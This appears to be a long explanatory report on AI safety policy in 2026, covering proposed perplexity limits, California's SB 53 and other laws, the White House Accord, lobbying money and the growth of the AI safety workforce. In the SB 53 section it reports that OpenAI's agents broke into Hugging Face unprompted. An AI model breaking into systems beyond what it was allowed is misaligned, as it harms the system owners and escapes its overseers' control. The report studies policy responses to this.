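Pachocki had proposed perplexity as a unit of measurement. It measures how badly a model predicts text, so better models have lower perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about what comes next is, on average, equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely options. Companies could agree on a minimum perplexity and promise not to train models below it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, even though *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him admitting that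 they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published the equivalent figures for Anthropic's models and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He said his reasons were Pachocki's article and his wish to avoid AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. He didn't agree to a limit.

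Kaplan's main concern about perplexity is that it measures a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve problems and write code. Companies could therefore obey the limit and still make their models more capable by doing more reinforcement learning. Kaplan also thinks the measure would be easy to game.

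Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated the size of this loophole. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved over time, at about 52% of the speed of the best such models (plausibly 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a year's progress would take nearly two years under a limit on perplexity, though it could take as little as 16 months. Companies would presumably also put more effort into whatever the limit didn't cover, making it even less effective. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies at all.

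So far, two rivals have shared data they would normally keep secret and have publicly discussed how to slow down together. This is a small gain for everyone who asked for a joint slowdown, and it would have seemed unlikely in 2023, but it falls far short of a promise to stop.

### Business as usual

The same companies were meanwhile launching more capable models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later that month. Anthropic's November share offering was worth about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press, and the company now has many more owners who stand to lose money if it stops. Company heads may sincerely want a joint slowdown and still race until they get one, as people usually do in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by carrying on whatever the other does. So it is hard to tell from their conduct whether they want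 a slowdown.

OpenAI's treatment of its own safety staff has raised more doubts. On 9 October, it announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak told the Associated Press that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. But the three fear the case has made colleagues more reluctant to disagree openly about safety, which could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

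Competition law is another obstacle to a conditional pause. American law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers usually end up paying more for less. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They alleged that the companies' leaders had reached an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

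The allegation does not fit well with how much the companies released that autumn. But a promise to stop if everyone else stops is fairly close to the kind of agreement the subscribers describe, and company lawyers can now cite a pending case when campaigners ask for such a promise. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption for AI companies, though they would welcome guidance from regulators.

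## Has public pressure produced binding rules on advanced AI?

Public pressure has helped produce a few binding rules on frontier AI, but they require much less than most people tell pollsters they want. Most Americans want AI companies to be required to meet independent safety standards, but no American law in force requires this before a company releases a frontier model. California makes large developers publish safety plans they write themselves, New York will do the same from 1 January 2027, and Congress has passed nothing comparable. The European Union has stricter rules, but it began writing them before ChatGPT was released.

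### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar disasters. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For the cheapest model covered, 10% would have been about $10 million.

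The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. The industry also had allies in Congress. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) recounts that eight of California's representatives took the unusual step of intervening on a state bill.

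Wiener then wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

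*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies know the most about their own models, so the law relies on them to design safety measures and disclose the supporting evidence. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims and use what they learn to write better rules later. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, also called compulsory transparency the right starting point in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

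But SB 53 lost some provisions before it became law, including a requirement for independent audits from 2030. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) also reported that late amendments reduced the number of employees who qualified for the bill's whistleblower protections.

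Campaigners deserve part of the credit for what survived. Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI, was an official sponsor of both bills, and sponsors in California usually help draft a bill and lobby for it. AI protests deserve much less credit, since they were still drawing only a few dozen people in the summer before SB 53 passed.

### The first test of SB 53

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho. Under that law, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. SB 1047 defined these incidents more broadly, to include a model acting without a user's request in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. That definition might have covered the break-in. Wiener now says Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

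In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, Ziosi still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents as one of the things California needed to fix.

California did take action against OpenAI by another route. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served the company with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 15 November he sued, accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). A state can bring a claim like that under ordinary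 consumer law, so the suit is weak evidence that SB 53 has given California a new power.

California apparently hasn't fined anyone under SB 53 yet. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without the safeguards its own framework called for. OpenAI disputed this.

### New York, Illinois and a comparison

New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it to resemble SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline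 than California's, and a new state office will oversee them.

According to AEI, Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. That brings to three the number of states that regulate frontier developers. The two laws with the longest histories lost their toughest provisions before a governor would sign them.

| Law | Main duties of the largest developers | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
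|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Safety plan, shutdown ability, outside audits, reasonable care | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | Vetoed |
| SB 53, California | Publish and follow a framework, report on new models and critical incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts 1 January 2027 |
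| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce severe risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

### Attempts to override state laws

Even these laws might not have survived. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. State officials from both parties, child safety groups and AI safety campaigners opposed the ban, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That winter, supporters of a ban tried and failed to attach one to the annual defence bill. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but the threat of a federal lawsuit may discourage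 legislators from passing new ones.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made the next attempt, proposing a federal framework that would override state AI laws for three years. It would also write existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

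By December Trahan had revised the proposal so that it no longer overrode stronger state laws. Two rival bills also left those laws in place. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, called this a remarkable shift in what was politically acceptable. Stopping the override is an achievement for people who want AI regulated, though they share the credit with governors who dislike federal interference and parents worried about chatbots.

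### What Congress did in September

Congress had an unusually strong reason to act in September 2026, after the summer's break-ins and the warnings from inside the companies. Members had already introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026).

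Bernie Sanders and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. The Republican John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on a narrower plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump dismissed the warnings as coming from "a lot of negative forces". Johnson argued that companies could slow down without Congress. The Republican senator John Kennedy had a bill for a "kill switch" controlled by the companies. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that he said passing an AI bill before the midterms would be impossible.

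On 29 September, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security. Warner sought unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the commerce committee, objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz said the bill gave the board too much authority and that federal standards must also deal with the "patchwork" of state laws.

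One objection doesn't show that most senators opposed the bill, because they never voted on it. But nobody who controlled the schedule arranged a vote. That week, the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

Companies that ask for regulation may want less of it than campaigners do. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Model evaluators would not have needed a licence, and some state laws would have been overridden. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called the draft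 weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A company could sincerely prefer a weak bill that the president might sign to a strong one he would veto, but it would also benefit from fewer obligations.

### The White House Accord

While Cruz was blocking Warner's bill, the heads of several AI companies were having lunch with Trump. The lunch produced a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". When reporters asked him why people should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he said, "Because they're outstanding people." Dario Amodei of Anthropic called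 the accord only "a start".

The Accord had four commitments but no dates. In early December the companies and Trump's AI task force agreed on some dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and a company that misses a date faces no penalty.

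Six powerful companies have agreed to do something new, and outside auditors could prove valuable. But a company that planned to change very little could sign a promise like this almost as readily as one that planned to change a lot, so signing is weak evidence that a company will change much. A binding rule is better evidence because it still applies when obeying it becomes expensive. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator who supported Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their share price.

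In 2023 the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments on AI from a group of companies that eventually grew to 16. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored how closely the companies' public conduct matched those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The weight-protection scores may be too harsh, since a company can guard its weights well without publishing how it does so. Outsiders can't tell whether a company is doing this, but an auditor with legal powers could check.

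Voluntary promises can become binding indirectly. SB 53 lets California fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework, so a company that wrote its Accord commitments into its framework would have to keep them or publish a revised framework with reasons for the change. The Accord also says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps".

The American government has some power over advanced AI even without a statute. Hashim and colleagues say that a bill requiring government approval before each release would, in effect, formalise what the Trump administration already does. But that kind of control depends on who is in office, because a president can drop it without anyone else's approval.

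### Europe and Britain

The EU AI Act has far larger penalties than any American AI law. A company with $10 billion in annual turnover could pay up to $300 million for breaking the Act's rules on the most capable models, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The EU rules require developers to look for severe risks, including loss of control, and reduce them. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers only on 2 August 2026, so it has had little time to use that power.

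The Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as AI that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, were due to apply in August 2026. After companies complained about the cost and the necessary technical standards ran late, the EU postponed most of these rules to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The delay mainly affects protections against present harms, such as biased decisions, and leaves the rules for frontier models in place.

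Activists on AI risk can't claim much of the credit for the EU's AI Act as a whole, because the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. They have a better claim to the chapter on general-purpose models, which the European Parliament and national governments negotiated during 2023, while the open letters were in the news. But ChatGPT had already made it obvious that the original draft lacked rules for such models.

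Before winning the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding regulation of the few companies that build the most powerful AI models. It still hasn't introduced a bill. In February 2025, The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed one partly to align with the Trump administration.

British campaigners have been good at recruiting politicians. ControlAI, a small nonprofit that wants binding rules on superintelligence, briefs lawmakers individually and asks them to sign a public statement. By December 2025, more than 100 members of the two houses of Parliament, about one in fourteen, had supported its campaign. Many of them are peers or backbenchers, who can ask questions and embarrass ministers but can't easily get a bill onto the government's timetable.

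### Why majorities often don't get their way

AI is not the first issue on which most people want a law and don't get one. The best-known study of this is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific change in federal policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people richer than 90% of the population, and counted how many of the most powerful interest groups were on each side.

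Policies that middle-income people liked passed more often, but their apparent influence almost vanished once Gilens and Page accounted for what richer people and interest groups wanted. Going from the lowest to the highest level of support among the rich raised a policy's estimated chance of adoption by 76 percentage points. The same change among middle-income people raised it by 3 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

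Critics have challenged this result in several ways. *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (Enns 2015) argued that the middle class and the rich usually want the same policies, so the middle class often gets what it wants even if politicians listen only to the rich. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien 2017) reanalyzed the same data and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich won 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir 2015) pointed out that the statistical model explained only about 7% of the variation in which policies passed.

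These are serious objections to the claim that ordinary Americans have no influence. They matter much less for a simpler finding in the same study, which doesn't depend on separating the preferences of the rich from everyone else's. When 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it within four years only about 43% of the time. This reflects how hard it is to change American law, since a bill must pass the House, usually win the support of 60 of 100 senators, and avoid a presidential veto.

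By that standard, a federal law is less likely than not even with strong support for AI safety standards, and the absence of one so far proves little. The four years, counted from the September 2026 polls, would run until September 2030. The estimate is rough because the data end before super PACs began and few of the questions were about new technology.

Few voters treat AI as a priority, so politicians can ignore public concern about it without much risk. Voters also agree on less than the polls suggest. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails, but someone who wants labels on deepfakes and someone who wants a ban on superintelligence could both say yes. Legislators still have to choose a particular rule, and lobbyists can have the most influence at that stage.

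### Lobbying and election money

AI companies have rapidly increased their lobbying, according to the spending reports they file with Congress. OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 over the same period. In 2025 each spent roughly $3 million. Meta spent about $26 million that year, though it also lobbies on subjects that have little to do with AI, such as privacy and children's use of social media.

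Much larger sums go into elections through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which opposes strict state rules on AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who now proposes limits on how capable AI may become. Meta had committed $65 million to its own super PACs by February 2026.

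Anthropic made the largest known contribution on the other side, giving $20 million that month to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. On those figures, opponents of strict rules had more than nine times as much money. If Public First reached its target of at least $50 million from all donors, they would have just under four times as much. These amounts were raised or promised early in the campaign and don't show what each side had spent by election day.

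The safety movement is also in an awkward position because its biggest election donor, Anthropic, builds frontier AI. Anthropic wants more regulation than Meta does, but its leaked bill suggests that it wants less than many campaigners do. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman, wrote on social media that he doesn't think Congress "will ever bite the hand that feeds it." He told Amodei that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them.

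### Results and openings

SB 53 is a result, since developers must now do something they could refuse to do before. The defeat of the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws is also a result. Most of the encouraging news since September is about developments that make a binding rule more likely but don't create one. ControlAI's recruitment of lawmakers is one of these, because Britain has added no law on frontier AI since they signed.

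On 12 November, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they want a court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The suit could produce a result quickly if it succeeded, but so far it shows only that activists have found a new way to ask for a halt. Judges are usually reluctant to stop an entire line of research over harm that hasn't happened yet, and here they would have to do it under a law written for things like false advertising.

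The midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January, but AI's role in the result is doubtful. Sanders called it a major campaign issue all over the country, while Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, found that it was rarely the headline issue. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, which suggests that investors expected consequences. Anthropic's record share offering still went ahead two weeks later, so their alarm was probably limited.

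The new Congress will have more AI safety initiatives to build on than the last one. Two Democrats and a Republican are founding the first House caucus on AI safety, and Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a joint committee modelled on the one that oversaw nuclear technology from 1946. Hashim and colleagues describe three substantial bills, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model. Trahan's FRONTIER Act is looser and has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, the strongest of the three and the only one with a Republican sponsor, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let officials limit how fast a company's models improve, a power closer to what PauseAI's marchers want than anything Congress has passed.

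SAFE is still a discussion draft, however, and any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will expire, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again. SAFE would allow emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If the president signed it on the new Congress's first day, those measures would begin in mid-2028.

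The president is unlikely to sign it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so Democrats would need many Republicans to join them. In September, Basu expected the deadlock to last until Trump leaves office in early 2029, whichever party won Congress. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the threat of a veto to push Democrats towards a lighter bill that Trump could accept. Similarly, SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law only after their sponsors gave up the provisions that worried the industry most.

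## Has the number of people working on AI safety followed public concern?

The AI safety field has grown since 2022, but only part of that growth looks like a response to public concern. Technical work began growing quickly around 2020, before concern jumped, and its growth doesn't seem to have sped up afterwards. Growth in governance work and campaigning did speed up in 2023. Far more people now want to join the field than it can employ, so more public concern would mostly increase the number of applicants it turns away.

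### Counting the field

The most detailed public count is by Stephen McAleese, who measures the field in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time workers count as one. His *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) gave a total of about 300 FTEs in technical work and 100 in non-technical work, mainly governance, policy and advocacy. In September 2025 he raised the figures to about 600 and 500.

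McAleese searched the web for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, and listed 70 technical and 45 non-technical ones. He used their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications to guess how many people at each worked on AI safety. For example, he put Anthropic at 40 technical full-time equivalents and the British government's institute at 50.

Readers pointed out that the list mostly covers organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it misses academics who do similar work under another name. It also leaves out many Chinese groups. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said the center had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 listed. Another reader noticed that McAleese had listed one organisation twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other.

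McAleese's count is particularly weak for the companies. It lists 10 non-technical FTEs each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and none for Anthropic. Together the big developers have about 110 people on the two lists. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people working on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". She meant that this was alarmingly few, but a large airliner holds around 300 people, nearly three times McAleese's total for the companies.

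One reader pointed out that McAleese's figures for past years had gone up with each revision, and inferred that the true number was probably 50% to 100% higher than his current estimate of 600 technical FTEs, or 900 to 1,200.

### How fast has it grown?

Growth from 400 to 1,100 in three years works out to about 40% a year. The curve McAleese fitted to his data on technical staff rises more slowly, at 21% a year, partly because it leaves out non-technical staff and goes back to 2010. The number of technical staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, which is 26% a year.

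The rest probably comes from a fuller list. For example, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, dates from 2016. In the discussion of the 2022 estimate, 5 FTEs seemed a good conservative figure for the centre, but the 2025 list gives it 25. Someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of those 25 were relevant, or about 6, so the centre's safety staff may hardly have grown.

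To see how much this matters, one can take the 2025 list and add up the staff of every organisation that already existed at the end of 2022:

| | 2022, first estimate | 2022, rebuilt from the 2025 list | 2025 | Yearly growth from the first estimate | Yearly growth from the rebuilt figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 400 | 600 | 26% | 14% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 300 | 500 | 71% | 19% |
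| Total | 400 | 700 | 1,100 | 40% | 16% |

The rebuilt figures understate growth because they use each organisation's 2025 size for 2022 as well. The first estimates overstate it because they left people out. The true growth rate for the whole field is probably between 16% and 40%. The fivefold rise in non-technical work is the least reliable number in the table.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. The model evaluator METR, one of the best-known organisations in the field, grew by 13%. It had 31 full-time equivalents on McAleese's 2025 list, and 35 staff by August 2026 according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of a Business Insider interview.

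### Before and after the jump of 2023

If the jump in public concern that Pew recorded in 2023 built the field, hiring should have picked up from then.

In McAleese's graphs, technical headcount grows slowly until 2020 and quickly after that, while non-technical headcount speeds up around 2023. But he gave each organisation its current size from the year it was founded. Google DeepMind therefore gets 30 safety researchers in 2010, which is surely wrong, and hiring by an existing organisation can't show up at all. The graphs are really a record of when today's organisations started. Sorting the 2025 list by founding year shows the same thing more directly:

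| Organisations founded in | Technical FTEs in 2025 | Non-technical FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | 20 | 45 |
| 2021–2022 | 252 | 67 |
| 2023–2024 | 219 | 184 |

The big jump in technical work came with organisations founded in 2021 and 2022, such as Anthropic and Redwood Research. Those founded in 2023 and 2024 employ slightly fewer people, or about the same number after removing the duplicate entry. They have had less time to hire, so growth may have accelerated somewhat after 2023, but by much less than in the earlier jump.

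Public concern can't have caused an increase that came before it. More likely, specialists noticed how fast AI was improving before the public did. OpenAI released GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT, in 2020, and it impressed researchers while most people had never heard of it. If progress in AI alarmed specialists first and the public three years later, headcount and public concern would both rise without either causing the other.

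Non-technical work fits much better with the idea that attention builds the field, since the number of FTEs nearly tripled between the last two rows. Of the 184 FTEs in the last row, 85 are at three public bodies: the British and American institutes and the European AI Office. Attention to AI in 2023 helped governments justify the two institutes, though it is unclear how much the open letters contributed. The European AI Office enforces a law that the European Commission proposed in 2021.

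Another 30 of the 184 are at PauseAI and ControlAI. McAleese's non-technical list includes nine advocacy organisations with a combined 79 FTEs, about a sixth of the total. The growth in headcount that might be cited as evidence that activism is building the field therefore partly consists of activists.

### Money

Public concern could help the field grow by bringing in money, but most philanthropic funding for AI safety seems to come from one foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which was funding this work years before ChatGPT. MATS, a research fellowship, says it could not run its next programmes without Coefficient Giving and two other donors, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. Public attention may have encouraged these donors to give more, but they were already convinced that AI was dangerous.

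The field also lacks people more than it lacks money. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants for AI safety. Together they give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but they leave promising projects unfunded because they don't have time to assess them. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, said it could raise the money to become many times bigger but couldn't find the people. It was offering salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界.

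Newcomers can also get small grants. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit best known for its introductory courses on AI safety, has awarded $5.3 million across 84 grants through one programme, an average of about $63,000 each. It has given another $1.5 million to people starting new projects in AI safety or biosecurity.

Some of the money that public concern attracts goes to politics. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that committees supporting AI safety had become major funders in the midterm elections, while Leading the Future, their main opponent, had received no new donations in the previous quarter. That money may help to pass laws, but it does not pay for researchers. The $20 million that Anthropic gave to one such group in February would pay 39 people for a year at METR's top salary, more people than METR employs.

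### Recruits

MATS is a good test of whether public concern affected recruitment, because it was already taking open applications before ChatGPT came out. In the summer of 2022 it accepted 33% of applicants. The following spring, as the open letters appeared and public concern jumped, it advertised more widely, including on YouTube and TikTok, and expected the average quality of applicants to fall. But MATS reported that it had "yet to see a massive influx" from these sources.

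The influx came later. By the summer of 2025, MATS was accepting 4.3% of applicants, according to its co-director, Ryan Kidd, in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*. That September, in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*, Kidd (2025) said that applications were growing by 70% a year and asked, "Is this the growth rate of AI safety?" He added that applications to BlueDot were growing 4.7-fold a year.

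Both increases happened while Pew's figures were flat. Public concern may still have had an effect, since someone who got worried in 2023 and started a degree might only now be looking for work. But if half the population stays equally worried, one would expect the number of recruits to stay fairly steady from year to year, not grow by 70%. Better advertising, high salaries and the improving abilities of AI systems could all have contributed to the growth.

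The number of people working on AI safety appears not to have kept pace with the number who want to join the field. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd reported that applications from would-be fellows were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers in the field grew only 1.25-fold. After two years at those rates, there would be 3.2 times as many applicants but fewer than 1.6 times as many researchers.

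John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 to find out what was holding the field back. Their main answer was a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few people properly, so organisations hire people who need little supervision, even when they have money for more staff. MATS also found that AI tools were making the problem worse. Experienced engineers can tell when an AI has written bad code, but beginners often accept it. Employers expect to need fewer junior staff within two to five years.

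Fellowships were nevertheless on course to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, around twice as many as McAleese counted in the entire field. If most had found jobs in AI safety, the field would have roughly tripled in a year, and there is no evidence that it did.

Most graduates of some programmes go on to work in the field. MATS reported in 2025 that 80% of those who finished before that year were working on AI safety or security, and it now gives 75% for everyone who finished before 2026. The drop may only mean that recent graduates are still looking for jobs. BlueDot's courses reach many more people, but a much smaller share of them end up in the field. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* says that BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and that "100s" now work on making AI go well. That is probably less than one in ten, though many presumably took a course out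 of curiosity.

The senior people whom employers want can also find it hard to enter the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law and policy. They called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made.

### Did the autumn of 2026 change anything?

The protests and warnings of September 2026 came too late to affect most recruitment figures. MATS closed applications for its winter cohort on 6 September, a few days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and successful applicants will start in January 2027. Many other programmes had also closed winter applications by October, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). Anyone who decided in September to work on AI safety might therefore not begin a fellowship until well into 2027.

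Anthropic's own fellowship programme was still open, and took applications for January until 18 October. It has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. People who wanted to help after reading Coxon's warning about Anthropic could apply there, but the company hasn't said how many did.

The figures from earlier in the year don't show a surge. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications and 126 offers for the summer 2026 cohort, an acceptance rate of 5.7%. A year earlier the rate was 4.3%. If the 2025 cohort had about 100 fellows, it received around 2,300 applications, slightly more than in 2026. Interest may have levelled off, or the same people may have spread their applications over more cohorts, since MATS ran an extra one in the autumn.

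A more recent case, though only an anecdote, suggests that attention does not automatically produce recruits. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes the launch of a two-week programme in San Francisco for people who want to found AI safety organisations. The organisers had just got funding, posted about the programme everywhere and expected a lot of interest, but in the first two days they got only five sign-ups, three of which were spam. After several days of hard work they filled all 30 places and turned good people away.

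### When safety staff leave

Departures from AI companies can reduce the AI safety field's capacity, leave it unchanged or increase it. Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and then founded METR, which now employs 35 people. Coxon's job was training models, so his resignation probably didn't reduce the number of safety staff.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October was a more direct loss. McAleese estimated that OpenAI had only 15 technical safety FTEs, which would make three people a fifth of the team, though the real team is surely bigger. The effect on those who stayed could matter more. The three fear that their colleagues will be less willing to work with independent experts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026), and that change would not show up in a headcount.

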